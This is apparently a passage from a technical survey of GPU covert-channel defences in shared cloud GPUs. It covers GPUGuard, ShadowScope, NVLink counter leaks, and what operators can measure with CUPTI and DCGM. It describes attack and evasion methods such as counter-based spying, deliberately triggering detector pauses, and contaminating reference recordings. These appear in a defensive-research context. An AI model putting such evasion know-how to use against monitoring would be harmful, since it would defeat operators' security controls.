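After an alarm, Tangram removes the contention that carries the message. According to the survey by Naghibijouybari and colleagues, the system first detects which resources the programs are competing for. It then places the programs in separate security domains at different levels of the chip. Programs in different domains may not share certain hardware.

The right level of separation depends on the channel. The special function unit channel relies mostly on a shared warp scheduler, so giving each program its own schedulers should remove most of the signal, even if both programs stay on the same SM. Separate schedulers would not close the constant-cache channel. For that, the system would have to divide the L1 cache or move the programs to different SMs. Closing a channel through the L2 cache or main memory requires separation at the level of the whole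 chip.

Each added level of separation leaves more hardware idle when one program doesn't need its share. Separating programs only as much as the contention requires limits this loss. Xu and colleagues measured an overhead of 8 to 23 per cent during an attack and no overhead when the detector flagged nothing.

Even with its isolation active, GPUGuard was 69 to 96 per cent faster than temporal partitioning, in which programs take turns using the whole GPU. Two jobs that need 100 minutes when they take turns would finish in about 51 to 59 minutes under GPUGuard. Taking turns is slow because a single program rarely keeps every part of a GPU busy, and other programs can't use the idle units.

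Programs that take turns on a GPU can still leak information. The survey describes an attack by Wei and colleagues in which a spy program shared a GPU with its victim by time slicing. Switching between the two programs left traces in the spy's performance counters, which the team used to infer details of the victim's neural network. This was a side channel rather than a covert channel, but it shows that one program can affect another's measurements even when they never run at the same time.

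### What a false alarm costs

Like COTSknight's, GPUGuard's false alarms are acceptable because the two flagged programs keep running, only more slowly. If a false alarm slows a pair as much as a true one does, the average slowdown for innocent pairs is between 0.085 × 8 and 0.085 × 23 per cent, or about 0.7 to 2 per cent. On the same assumption, permanently isolating every pair would slow them by 8 to 23 per cent.

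The assumption could be wrong in either direction. The innocent pairs that set off alarms are probably those that compete most for the hardware. When the system divides the hardware, they may lose more performance than average, or they may gain, as some programs did under COTSknight, because they stop interfering with each other.

The estimate also depends on how long the isolation lasts. If the 8.5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to each window and the system keeps a flagged pair apart until one of the programs ends, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent windows is $1-0.915^{10}$, or 59 per cent. By then the average slowdown would be about 5 to 14 per cent, and most of the advantage over permanent isolation would be lost. However, successive windows from the same programs resemble each other, so false alarms would probably be concentrated in fewer pairs and the average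 slowdown would be lower.

Releasing pairs from isolation quickly shortens the slowdown for innocent programs, but it would also let the defence itself become a covert channel. A sender could deliberately set off the detector, and the receiver would detect each alarm by noticing that its own work had slowed down. Keeping the pair apart for a minimum time after every alarm would make this channel very slow, but it would also slow innocent programs for longer. Permanent isolation avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what the sender does.

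Tangram, rather than the detector, keeps the slowdown from a false alarm small. An operator with only the detector might make flagged pairs take turns on the whole GPU. Based on figures from Xu and colleagues, this roughly doubles the running time compared with unrestricted sharing. At the same false positive rate, the average slowdown for innocent pairs would rise to about 8.5 per cent.

A mild response to alarms makes false ones tolerable but doesn't reduce the harm from missed attacks, so it makes sense to set the thresholds low and accept more false alarms in order to miss as few attacks as possible. GPUGuard fits this approach, with perfect sensitivity and a fairly high false positive rate.

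As with COTSknight, isolating programs after an alarm may come too late to protect a short secret. A detector that needed just one millisecond to catch the fastest Kepler channel would let through about 4,250 bits. An operator who must protect an encryption key would need to isolate the programs from the start.

### Later work

Few researchers have followed GPUGuard. In their section on discrete GPUs (those on a separate card), Naghibijouybari and colleagues name only GPUGuard and MIG as defences against a spy running on the same GPU. The other defences in that section protect encryption against an attacker who times it from the CPU. RCoal, for example, randomises how the GPU combines the memory requests of neighbouring threads, so the running time reveals less about the key. BCoal pads the number of requests to one of a few fixed values. Neither is a detector, and neither would stop two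 colluding programs from competing for an arithmetic unit.

MIG may be one reason for the lack of interest in detection, since it separates customers permanently and can't raise a false alarm. But it loses the fine-grained sharing that GPUGuard was designed to preserve, because an SM that is idle in one customer's instance can't speed up work in another.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), which studies attacks between GPUs in the same server, proposes extending the idea behind GPUGuard to such systems but does not test it. The operator would monitor L2 cache activity, memory activity and traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, and would partition the hardware when contention appeared. *ShadowScope* (2025) uses GPU counters to check that a known kernel is running as it should, rather than to detect covert channels.

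As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a covert-channel detector on a commercial data-centre GPU. Attack research is well ahead. Han and Talbot ran their covert channels on three generations of these GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100.

Even a detector that worked on such a chip might not cover the whole GPU. *PAGE404*, which names GPUGuard and *ShadowScope* as existing counter-based defences, points out that MIG divides the performance counters between instances. A detector that reads one instance's counters is therefore unlikely to detect an attacker in another. The paper suggests monitoring from the host instead, where the operator could compare activity across all instances.

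## Can anomaly detection work with the counters of real GPUs?

The most direct evidence comes from *ShadowScope*, a system that compares a kernel's counter readings with a record of the same kernel's normal behaviour. The tests used two commercial NVIDIA cards, a Tesla V100 for data centres and a GeForce RTX 4060 for desktop computers. They covered corrupted kernels, Rowhammer (an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows) and attacks that slow down other programs, but not covert channels. The results show how well real counters reveal that a known program has gone wrong, which is an easier problem than finding two unknown programs that signal to each other.

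Engineers call such a record a golden model. The idea comes from chip design, where they check a new circuit against a trusted reference. Researchers have since used it to check running software, mostly on simple processors and with programs that behave the same way every time. A GPU is less predictable. Blocks can land on different SMs from one run to the next, other work delays some of them, and a different input can change the pattern of memory accesses. As a result, a long recording soon no longer lines up with its reference. ShadowScope therefore cuts the recording into segments, usually one per kernel, and checks each separately, so that a delay in one does not affect the comparison of the next.

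### Marking and recording the kernels

The team marks the boundaries between segments by inserting a tiny extra kernel before and after each kernel they want to check. The extra kernel runs 160 threads, and each performs one compare-and-swap, an atomic operation that replaces a value in memory only if the current value matches one the thread supplies. Ordinary benchmark kernels rarely use this operation, so a burst of it in the counters indicates a boundary.

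To detect corrupted kernels, ShadowScope reads four counters: instructions executed, loads from the GPU's main memory, stores to it, and compare-and-swaps. Each of the V100's 80 SMs has its own counts, so one sample contains 320 values. A thread on the CPU collects the samples while the kernel runs. The V100's generation offers 82 events, but ShadowScope reports that only events the chip counts at the same level can be combined. Some memory events, for example, have one count for every five SMs, so they can't be grouped with events that have one count per SM. For Rowhammer and the slowdown attack, ShadowScope instead uses counters for memory reads and L2 cache requests.

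A program sends the boundary markers through shared hardware, and the team describes them as covert channel signals. A marker can also carry details such as the input size, which the checker uses to pick the right golden trace. No security policy forbids these signals, so they aren't a covert channel in the strict sense, but they show how easily a program can encode information in the counters.

The markers also create a weakness, because the program under inspection signals where its own segments begin and which golden trace applies to them. A malicious tenant who controls the whole program could send false markers. Relying on the markers is reasonable under ShadowScope's assumptions, where the attacker corrupts an honest program or runs beside it.

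### Comparing two traces

ShadowScope compares a new trace with the golden one by cross-correlation. This is nearly the same calculation that CC-Hunter uses to look for turn-taking in a cache, except that it compares two different series instead of one series with a shifted copy of itself. In its usual normalised form, for golden readings $G_i$, new readings $T_i$ and a shift of $k$ readings, the coefficient is

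$$\rho_k = \frac{\sum_i (G_i-\bar{G})(T_{i+k}-\bar{T})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (G_i-\bar{G})^2\,\sum_i (T_{i+k}-\bar{T})^2}}$$

where the sums and means cover the readings that overlap. The checker tries different shifts and keeps the best result.

Suppose the golden trace of a short kernel is 2, 8, 8, 2, in thousands of instructions per reading. If a new run starts one reading late and gives 2, 2, 8, 8, 2, shifting it by one reading aligns the two traces and gives a coefficient of 1. If an attack cuts the busy phase short and the trace becomes 2, 8, 2, 2, the best coefficient at any shift is about 0.58. ShadowScope counts a segment as matching when the coefficient is above 0.8, so it would accept the late run and reject the shortened one. It raises an alarm only after four mismatches in a row, so that isolated disturbances don't trigger one.

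Scaling every value in a trace by the same factor does not change the coefficient. The trace 4, 16, 16, 4 also scores 1 against the golden trace, although the kernel executed twice as many instructions. Cross-correlation therefore detects changes in the order or duration of a kernel's operations well, but detects a uniform increase or decrease in its activity poorly.

### Results on two cards

For each benchmark program, the team recorded 100 golden traces, 100 normal traces to measure false alarms, and 100 traces during an attack. In the buffer overflow attack, an input too long for its buffer overwrites a neighbouring pointer and redirects the kernel to the attacker's code. In the skipped-layer attack, the attacker replaces one kernel of a neural network with a kernel that does nothing, which ruins the network's predictions.

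| Attack | Card | Programs | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | V100 | 7 | 96% | 9% | 25% |
| Skipped layers | V100 | 4 | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Slowdown | RTX 4060 | 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

These are good results for counters that NVIDIA designed for tuning programs, but some are less relevant to covert channels than others. The skipped-layer attack is the least relevant, because the checker can detect it by counting markers, and a covert-channel sender has no reason to skip part of its program's work. In the test on CifarNet, a small image-recognition network, a normal run shows eight kernels, and under attack the second is missing.

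The slowdown attack is the closest to a covert channel, since it disturbs other programs through shared memory, but it is far more disruptive. It abuses a protective feature of modern memory chips to block whole banks of memory, and can make other programs run up to 4.8 times slower. In the 2017 channel over the special function units, the sender lengthened each of the receiver's operations by only a third. The L2 cache and memory counters cover traffic from the whole chip, so ShadowScope's readings probably included the attacker's own heavy memory traffic as well as its effect on the victim. A channel inside a single SM would not produce comparable traffic.

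The four counters in the buffer overflow test would not suit such a channel either, because they measure how much work a kernel does rather than how long it waits. In the Kepler cache channel, the receiver executes the same reads for a 0 and a 1, but they take longer for a 1. These reads go to the constant cache, so they shouldn't be counted as ordinary loads from main memory. Of the four counts, only the number of instructions per sample would change noticeably. An operator would have to choose counters for cache misses or stalled warps instead, and record new golden traces with them.

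ShadowScope also responds to an alarm by stopping the kernel. At the false alarm rate in the buffer overflow test, it would stop about 9 per cent of benign runs. False alarms would therefore be far more disruptive than under COTSknight or GPUGuard.

### Short kernels

Much of that 9 per cent comes from programs with very short kernels. The sorting benchmark sortingNetworks had the worst results, with ShadowScope detecting 87 per cent of attacks and flagging 25 per cent of normal runs. Its kernels finish so quickly that the profiler took fewer than 20 readings from each. Four of the seven programs in the same test had no false alarms. In the Rowhammer and slowdown tests, the data-compression benchmark huffman had the highest false-alarm rate, and the team saw accuracy fall when a kernel yielded fewer than 50 readings.

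A correlation calculated from so few readings can fall below the threshold by chance. Suppose that normal runs of a kernel have a true correlation of 0.85 with the golden trace, and that the readings are independent. About a quarter of segments with 20 readings would then fall below 0.8, compared with a little over 1 per cent of segments with 200. Requiring four mismatches in a row would stop many of these from raising false alarms, but not in a program whose kernels are nearly all short.

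Newer software may ease this problem. Since version 12.6 of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, CUPTI has had a function that samples the counters at fixed intervals on GPUs from the Turing generation onwards. The V100 is older than Turing, so repeating the buffer overflow tests with this function would require a different card. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for CUPTI, CUDA 13.0 dropped the interface that ShadowScope uses, and any call to it now returns an error.

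On many recent GPUs, NVIDIA's *CUPTI PM Sampling API* lets a sufficiently privileged user set the sampling interval in nanoseconds. The default in NVIDIA's Python version is 10 microseconds, so a kernel has to run for 200 microseconds to yield 20 readings and for 500 microseconds to yield 50. With a reading every microsecond, 50 readings would take only 50 microseconds. The API still accepts only counters that the hardware can read in a single run.

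A ten-microsecond sampling interval is still too long to follow the individual bits of the fastest channel on an H100. But an anomaly detector can work without following each bit, because it needs only a lasting difference between readings with and without signalling. ShadowScope's published error rates all come from the old interface, so the benefit of faster sampling for detecting real attacks is still unknown.

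### Other programs on the GPU

The team recorded its golden and normal traces with only the benchmarks running. It tested the effect of other programs separately, using AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. It recorded 20 traces of AlexNet alone and 20 under each condition with other programs, then compared them using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series to align them before measuring their similarity. A score of 1 means the traces are identical.

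AlexNet scored 0.982 on average when it ran alone. The score declined to 0.953 with up to three more copies of AlexNet running beside it, and to 0.897 with VecAdd, a simple program that adds two lists of numbers. The team still considers 0.897 a strong similarity but warns that it may cause more false alarms. It is unclear how many more, because the alarm threshold of 0.8 applies to cross-correlation, whose scale is not interchangeable with that of time warping. Time warping is also designed to allow for some delays, so the score may understate how much another program changes the timing.

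A lower score may mean that the neighbour really slows AlexNet down, or that the neighbour's events are included in AlexNet's counts. *ShadowScope* names this mixing of counts as a limitation of today's counters, and its test doesn't separate the two effects. The difference matters for covert-channel detection because real slowing is the trace the operator is looking for, while mixed counts are only noise.

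Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026), in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, ran into an extreme form of the mixing problem. They sampled 20 coarse measurements, such as power, temperature and clock speed, ten times a second on an NVIDIA L40S in a university cluster. When they allowed other users' jobs on the GPU, a recording meant to capture an idle GPU showed its SMs as 99 per cent busy. They solved this by reserving the whole GPU.

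Their six test workloads then had clearly different averages. For example, Rowhammer and a stand-in for AI training both kept the SMs fully busy, but Rowhammer drew 237 watts and the stand-in drew 349. Benda and colleagues report these differences rather than detection and false positive rates, and they ran each workload alone on the GPU. An operator looking for covert channels can't reserve the GPU in this way, because a channel needs two programs.

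The operator could instead record the golden traces while ordinary neighbours are running. Normal runs would then score better, but a wider range of behaviour would count as normal. If that range includes a neighbour that slows AlexNet as much as VecAdd does, it may also include a sender that slows it by the same amount. A detector could still tell the two apart by the rhythm of the slowdown, as CC-Hunter does, but ShadowScope does not test for rhythm.

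### A checker on the chip

The team proposes ShadowScope+, which would get around the limits of existing counters by adding a small checking circuit to the GPU. Each SM would have eight counters of its own and send their values over the chip's internal network at the end of every sampling window. The checker would add up the values from all the SMs that run the kernel and compare the totals with the golden ones. If they differed too much, it would have the kernel stopped and notify the CPU. ShadowScope+ could sample faster because it would take and compare the readings without involving the CPU or the driver.

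The team tested the design on a simulated small Fermi-generation GPU with 15 SMs. Programs ran 4.6 per cent slower on average, because the readings and the golden values compete with the programs' own data for the network and memory. The slowdown ranged from 0.4 per cent for a sorting program to 9.2 per cent for CifarNet. The added circuits would increase the chip's area by about 0.03 per cent.

There is less evidence for the accuracy of ShadowScope+ than for that of the software version. On four small benchmarks, corrupted runs had an average similarity to normal runs of between 0.018 and 0.088, and the team treats anything under 0.1 as low. The checker also detected a missing layer in each of two neural networks. These scores suggest that corrupted kernels are easy to recognise in a simulator, but they don't give a false positive rate, and the team did not repeat the Rowhammer or slowdown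 tests.

Adding up the counts from all the SMs would also make a covert channel harder to find. On an 80-SM chip where each SM normally has about the same number of cache misses, signalling that doubled the misses on one SM would raise the total by only 1.25 per cent. The software version keeps a separate reading for each SM, so it could show the full doubling.

### Programs the operator has never seen

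ShadowScope needs trusted runs of every kernel it checks, but a cloud customer usually brings programs that the operator has never run, and may change them daily. The operator could build the golden model from a program's first few runs. However, if a sender was already signalling in those runs, the model would include the signalling, and the detector would raise an alarm only when the sender stopped.

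*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured how a faulty reference affects this kind of detector. The detector in the experiment looked for hidden AI training rather than covert channels, and it used the current drawn by a single NVIDIA H200 instead of performance counters. But it also learned only from permitted work and flagged everything else. The permitted work was a small AI model that read prompts, generated text or sat idle.

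The detector scored each five-second window by how unusual it was compared with a reference set of recordings. The alarm threshold was the score that 5 per cent of windows in a second set exceeded. When the reference set was complete, the detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows with training, including training the operator had tried to disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of text-generation windows on the test day.

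Kimpson then made the reference incomplete. With only text generation in both sets, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time, an obvious failure. When Kimpson added idle recordings to the threshold set alone, their unusual scores pushed the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 periods of hidden training on the test day. It also raised no alarm during text generation or idling, so an operator would have seen no sign of a problem.

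Contaminated recordings had the same effect. When Kimpson added just 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the threshold, the detector no longer flagged any of the training in one run that shared the GPU with permitted work. The effect of contaminating the other set depended on the type of training. Once ordinary training made up 7 per cent of that set, the detector accepted all of another ordinary training run, but it still detected the run that shared the GPU until the percentage of training was much higher.

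The exact percentages depend on Kimpson's threshold rule. ShadowScope's fixed limit of 0.8 can't be manipulated in the same way, but its golden traces can, and a lack of alarms would not show whether the detector was working or missing attacks. Kimpson recommends testing such a detector with known examples of forbidden work that resemble what it should find. The resemblance matters because the detector still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training after the 18 windows were in place. For covert channels, the operator could run a weak test channel between two of its own programs and check whether the detector flags it.

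References also go out of date. Kimpson built some from about four minutes of text generation on one day, and they flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run but 29 per cent of text generation from other days. The ShadowScope team expects operators will need to record each golden model only once. Counter readings may be steadier than supply current, but changes to drivers, clock speeds or cooling could require new recordings.

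Operators who can't know each program might try to model broad kinds of work instead. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to distinguish AI training from other work on nine NVIDIA GPU models. Unlike a golden model, it learned from labelled examples of both. It used nine coarse signals, including power draw and memory use, read once a second. On runs left out of its training data, it detected 98.9 per cent of AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Classifiers trained on one data-centre GPU were over 90 per cent accurate on other data-centre models, but those trained on desktop or laptop cards were often less than 50 per cent accurate on data-centre models.

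So a model of GPU work doesn't have to include every run in advance. But training is easy to see at this resolution because it changes the load on the whole chip for minutes or hours. The first Kepler cache channel sends about 42,000 bits between two of these readings, and a program that sends covert signals while training a network would still look like training. Finer readings can slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 per cent for a monitoring system that reads counters through NVIDIA's kernel-measurement tool, which would turn a one-minute job into one of 13 to 54 minutes.

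### Where a golden model could fit

The method best suits a fixed inference service, where the operator runs the same neural network with the same kernels on the same type of GPU for months. The operator can record golden traces on a reserved GPU before the service opens to customers. It can also insert the markers and run the profiler inside the service's own process. ShadowScope needs this access because its profiler can only read kernels in its own context.

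If an attacker later takes over such a service and turns it into a sender, the service has to run the signalling code. This resembles the buffer overflow test, in which ShadowScope caught an average of 96 per cent of the corrupted runs. The operator wouldn't need a golden model of the receiver, because catching the sender is enough. But ShadowScope checks each kernel separately, so a sender that signalled only through the pauses between unchanged kernels could pass every comparison.

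Even a fixed service varies from one request to the next. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the detector flagged all prompt reading, although the same network was running. A service with eight batch sizes, five ranges of prompt length and three types of GPU would have 120 combinations. If each combination needed 100 golden traces, as in ShadowScope, the operator would have to make 12,000 recordings, and perhaps repeat them after a major software update.

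On GPUs that customers rent for their own programs, a golden model could cover only the kernels that the operator recognises. Many AI programs use standard kernels from NVIDIA's libraries, for example for matrix multiplication, and the operator could record counter readings for those in advance. The operator would still have no reference for kernels that customers write themselves, and a sender and receiver would most likely put their code there.

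## What can a cloud operator actually measure?

NVIDIA once let ordinary users read the performance counters of any GPU they used, but it now restricts them to administrators by default because attackers could also use them to spy. What an operator can measure therefore depends on who controls the driver (the software through which programs use the GPU). It also depends on how the operator divides the chip between customers.

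### Why NVIDIA restricted the counters

In *Rendered Insecure*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018) showed that a program with ordinary user rights could spy on another program through GPU counters. Each program could see only the counts for its own kernels, but the victim's work changed those counts. For example, if the victim's kernel pushed the spy's data out of a cache, the spy's cache-miss count went up.

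The team used this side channel to reconstruct the internal structure of a neural network. The spy placed at least one block of threads on every SM and had different threads use the arithmetic units, the caches and main memory at the same time. Contention for any of these resources then showed up in one of the spy's counters. The team confirmed the leaks on three NVIDIA cards (a Tesla K40, a GeForce GTX 745 and a Titan V) and published detailed results for the GTX 745.

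This shows that contention between two programs can leave a readable trace in the performance counters on commercial GPUs. That trace can help a defender, but anyone who can read it can also use it to spy.

The team reported the problem to NVIDIA. The problem is now catalogued as CVE-2018-6260, according to the longer journal version, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019). Starting with driver 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, NVIDIA limited the counters to administrators unless an administrator gives other users access. Ordinary users can still trace their programs, that is, record when kernels start and stop. NVIDIA also blocked tracing in CUDA 10.1 but restored it in CUDA 10.2.

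The restriction closed only one of the leaks described in *Rendered Insecure*. A spy could also time its own operations or repeatedly check how much GPU memory was free. Free memory alone revealed which of 200 popular websites a user had opened, with about 90 per cent accuracy, when the browser used the GPU to draw its pages.

### Who can open the counters today

On Linux, the driver parameter RmProfilingAdminOnly shows who can access the counters. A value of 1 reserves them for administrators, and 0 opens them to everyone. In *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users*, Kambli explains how to change it on machines from the cloud provider Crusoe, using an H100 as the example. The user adds one line to the driver's configuration, rebuilds the files that Linux loads at startup, and restarts the machine. A customer with administrator rights on the machine can therefore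 open the counters without any action by the provider.

NVIDIA introduced finer-grained permissions with driver R610. These include profiler-context, which covers measurements within a single CUDA context; profiler-device, which adds measurements of the whole GPU; and trace-device, which covers hardware tracing. An administrator can grant each permission to a single user or a group. An operator could therefore run a monitor under its own account with profiler-device and give tenants none of these permissions.

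A permission granted through the new system applies to every GPU the user can already reach and can't be limited to one of them. Setting the older parameter to 0 overrides these permissions and gives everyone full access. Setting it to 1 no longer guarantees that only administrators can read the counters, because other users may have permissions from the new system. Anyone auditing a server therefore has to check both the parameter and the new permissions.

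The narrower profiler-context permission lets tenants profile only their own work. In principle it would still allow the attack in *Rendered Insecure* wherever a tenant can profile while another tenant is using the same hardware, because the spy in that attack read only its own counters.

### Counters that leak between customers

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) found a more direct leak in the counters for the NVLink connections between GPUs. Most of these counters come in two versions, "user" and "total", and NVIDIA had not documented the difference. To find out, the team ran a program that read both versions while continuously copying data from one GPU to another. Meanwhile, the 3D graphics program Blender rendered five frames using the same link. Blender's five transfers were clearly visible in the total counters but did not appear in the user counters. With a certain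 setting off, the counters also gave separate values for each physical link.

A total counter can therefore carry a message between colluding programs. Zhang and colleagues built such a covert channel, LeakyCounterLink. Its receiver reads the sender's traffic from a counter, so it doesn't need to slow anything down or be slowed down itself. This undermines an assumption behind contention-based detectors such as CC-Hunter, that the receiver must compete for the shared hardware to read a bit.

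The leak even crossed the boundary between virtual machines on Google's cloud. The attacker and the victim had separate V100 GPUs, but an unused NVLink still connected them. By reading the counters in its own machine, the attacker could tell which 3D character the victim was rendering, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false identifications) above 88 per cent. Restricting counter access on the victim's machine would not have helped. According to Zhang and colleagues, the major cloud providers let customers install any driver version, so an attacker can install one that predates the restriction. Judging by Kambli's instructions, a customer with administrator rights may not even need the older driver.

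Zhang and colleagues tested only P100 and V100 GPUs, so it is unclear whether newer chips' counters leak in the same way. They also built a channel that works by timing contention on the link and needs no counters.

A defender could use the same pair of counters to estimate how much traffic comes from other programs, by subtracting the user count from the total. Most GPU counters provide less information about whose activity they measure. The estimate would be rough because the user counters leave out packet headers, and it wouldn't identify the other programs.

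An operator who controls the driver can monitor the counters while keeping them hidden from tenants. But many tenants have good reason to profile their own code. They can't tune their programs properly without the counters, yet if the operator grants access, some may read their neighbours' activity or use the counters as a covert channel. As a compromise, *Rendered Insecure* suggested limiting how often programs can take readings or how precise the readings are. An operator could apply such limits to tenants and exempt its own monitor, but NVIDIA's permissions only grant or deny access.

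### Reading another customer's kernels

Even an administrator can't use every profiling tool on every program. CUPTI's most detailed counter readings come from range profiling, which measures either a single kernel or a chosen section of a program. NVIDIA ties each range-profiling session to one CUDA context, so the profiler has to run inside the process it measures. The same restriction applied to the older interface that ShadowScope used. An operator who starts the tenants' programs could load a profiling library into each one, but a tenant who controls the process could try to remove the library or feed it false information.

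The profiler can also disturb what it measures. In its automatic mode, it makes each kernel wait for the previous one to finish, which NVIDIA warns can freeze programs whose kernels depend on each other. Another mode avoids this wait, but someone has to manually mark the ranges to profile.

More importantly, NVIDIA does not support range profiling under MPS, which Han and Talbot used for their fastest channel.

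PM Sampling avoids the same-context rule because the monitor specifies a GPU rather than a context. Each reading has a start and end time and should include the work of every program on the GPU, but it doesn't show each program's share. NVIDIA still offers the interface in CUDA 13.5. Operators should use the version in CUDA 12.8 or later, because earlier ones could collect data from the wrong GPU on servers with several.

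The default interval of 10 microseconds gives two or three readings per bit of the first Kepler cache channel. But NVIDIA says that the highest usable rate is lower on larger and busier chips, and a shared data-centre GPU is usually both. If software doesn't collect the readings quickly enough, the buffer overflows. By default, the buffer then keeps the oldest readings and loses the new ones, according to *cupti.pm_sampling*, NVIDIA's manual for the Python version. An attacker might be able to cause a gap in the readings by loading the GPU heavily just before signalling.

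Continuous sampling also produces a lot of data. At the default interval, a server with eight GPUs produces 800,000 readings a second, each with a value for every chosen counter. By default, the Python version retrieves at most 10,000 readings at a time, which covers a tenth of a second on one GPU. NVIDIA warns that converting the readings into usable values takes a lot of computation.

NVIDIA explains that the A100's sampling interval is a set number of clock cycles rather than a fixed time. The clock speed varies by default, so evenly spaced signals could look irregular if a detector only counted readings. Software can correct for this using the recorded times, or the operator can try to lock the clock.

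### Continuous monitoring with DCGM

Most operators of large GPU clusters need a lighter tool, such as NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which runs in the background and reports how busy each GPU is. DCGM takes one reading per second by default and at most one every 100 milliseconds, according to NVIDIA's *Profiling* guide. Each reading is an average over the interval, and NVIDIA states that the reading can't show which kernel or instruction caused a value.

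Even at DCGM's highest sampling rate, the first Kepler cache channel can send about 4,200 bits between two readings. On an H100, Han and Talbot's channel could send 4.4 million bits in the same interval. A golden-model detector would also struggle, since ShadowScope lost accuracy on kernels with fewer than 50 readings, and DCGM takes five seconds to collect that many.

| Interface | Coverage | Time resolution | Main obstacle for a monitor |
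|---|---|---|---|
| CUPTI range profiling | One CUDA context | One result per kernel or chosen range | Has to run inside the tenant's process |
| CUPTI PM Sampling | Whole GPU | 10 microseconds by default in Python | Rate falls on large, busy chips |
| DCGM | Whole GPU or MIG instance | 1 second by default, 100 milliseconds at best | Gives only averages |

The hardware also restricts which measurements an operator can take at the same time. On a T4, for example, DCGM can measure SM activity, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and the activity of tensor cores (units for matrix multiplication) together, but not with 64-bit arithmetic. On a V100, it can't measure SM activity and tensor-core activity together. When an operator requests an incompatible set, DCGM switches between groups of measurements and estimates each value from samples.

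At high reading rates, this switching makes DCGM return zeros for some measurements. If an anomaly detector treats those zeros as real readings, the GPU will appear to stop and restart repeatedly, which looks rather like signalling. PM Sampling avoids the problem by rejecting incompatible sets of measurements.

### When the tenant wants to profile too

DCGM and NVIDIA's developer tools use the same counter hardware, so one may fail with a resource-in-use error while the other is using it. NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's counter readings while a developer tool runs. The pause applies to everything the server's DCGM service monitors, so if one customer profiles a program on one of eight GPUs, the operator can lose these measurements for all eight.

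If the operator pauses DCGM whenever a customer asks to use a profiler, a sender can easily avoid monitoring by asking for one and signaling during the pause. The operator could make sure that no other customer shares the GPU during that time, though this would leave some hardware idle. It could also offer profiling only on reserved GPUs.

The operator's own tools also interfere with each other. NVIDIA suggests using DCGM to find a GPU that behaves oddly and then examining it with a detailed profiler. This works for performance problems because a slow program will usually still be slow a few minutes later, but a covert channel may have finished by then.

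### Access in different cloud arrangements

Customers can use a GPU in several ways. On a bare-metal server, programs run on the machine's own operating system, without a virtual machine. Containers package each customer's programs separately but use the host's operating system and driver. With passthrough, a virtual machine gets a whole physical GPU and runs its own driver. A virtual GPU (vGPU) lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU. In confidential computing, the hardware protects a customer's code and data even from the operator.

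The table below draws on NVIDIA's permission rules, CUPTI guide and release notes, special configurations page, and DCGM guide. "Not documented" means these sources appear to give no rule for the case. The first two rows assume the operator keeps the administrator rights.

| Arrangement | Detailed counters through CUPTI | Averages through DCGM |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Yes | Yes, on data-centre GPUs since Volta |
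| Containers on the operator's driver | Yes, from the host; in a container only with permission | Yes, from the host |
| Programs sharing a GPU under MPS | Range profiling: no. PM Sampling: not documented | Not documented |
| Whole GPU passed through to a virtual machine | Inside the machine: yes, for its administrator. From outside: not documented | Not documented |
| Virtual GPU | Inside the machine: yes, if the operator enables it. From outside: not documented | Not documented |
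| MIG | Yes, but no valid data for units that parts of an instance share | Yes, for the whole GPU and each instance |
| Confidential computing | Older Profiling API: no. Newer interfaces: not documented | Not documented |

Containers are the easiest case for an operator, who can read the counters from the host and block customers from reading them. However, a customer can read them too if the operator starts the customer's container with the broad Linux permission SYS_ADMIN.

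With passthrough, the customer's own driver controls the counters, so the operator would probably need the customer's cooperation to read them. Lacking that access matters less here because one customer has the whole GPU, so two customers can't compete for its caches or arithmetic units at the same time. They could still communicate over the links between GPUs, as NVBleed's counter readings across virtual machines suggest.

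Virtual GPUs are harder to monitor, because several customers can share one chip while each has a separate virtual machine. The operator can turn on profiling for each virtual GPU with the enable_profiling setting, but this makes the counters available inside the customer's virtual machine. The operator would have to run a defensive monitor there, where a customer with administrator rights could interfere with it. The older interface that ShadowScope used was never an alternative, because NVIDIA did not support it on virtual GPUs.

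DCGM gives the operator the clearest view of each customer when the GPU uses MIG. In NVIDIA's example, two instances of an A100 were each about 98.6 per cent busy, while the whole GPU was 84.5 per cent busy because the instances covered only 84 of the 98 SMs available to MIG. An operator can therefore see which customer is active. But NVIDIA says that programs in other instances don't affect the detailed measurements of a profiled instance, which supports the warning in *PAGE404* about channels between instances.

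Monitoring is hardest to reconcile with confidential computing. *Rendered Insecure* showed that counters reveal something about a program's activity, and confidential computing is meant to keep that information from the operator. A customer might allow a few coarse measurements, but the more closely the counters describe a program's memory accesses, the more they could reveal about its data.

There does not seem to be comparable documentation of what AMD allows in each of the arrangements above. *Rendered Insecure* noted in 2018 that AMD also offered performance counters on Linux and Windows, and *NVBleed* mentions AMD interfaces for measuring memory and communication. For everyday monitoring, *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the third-party cluster tool Omnia, lists AMD figures for compute-unit and memory-controller utilisation, both as percentages.

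### Utilisation and conflicts

Operators routinely see percentages like these. NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*, a guide for its cluster-management platform Run:ai, lists SM activity, memory bandwidth, the use of different arithmetic units and overall engine use, all of which come from DCGM. These metrics show how much work a GPU is doing, but detecting a covert channel requires knowing when one program's work delayed another's. Those delays can be almost unrelated to the amount of work.

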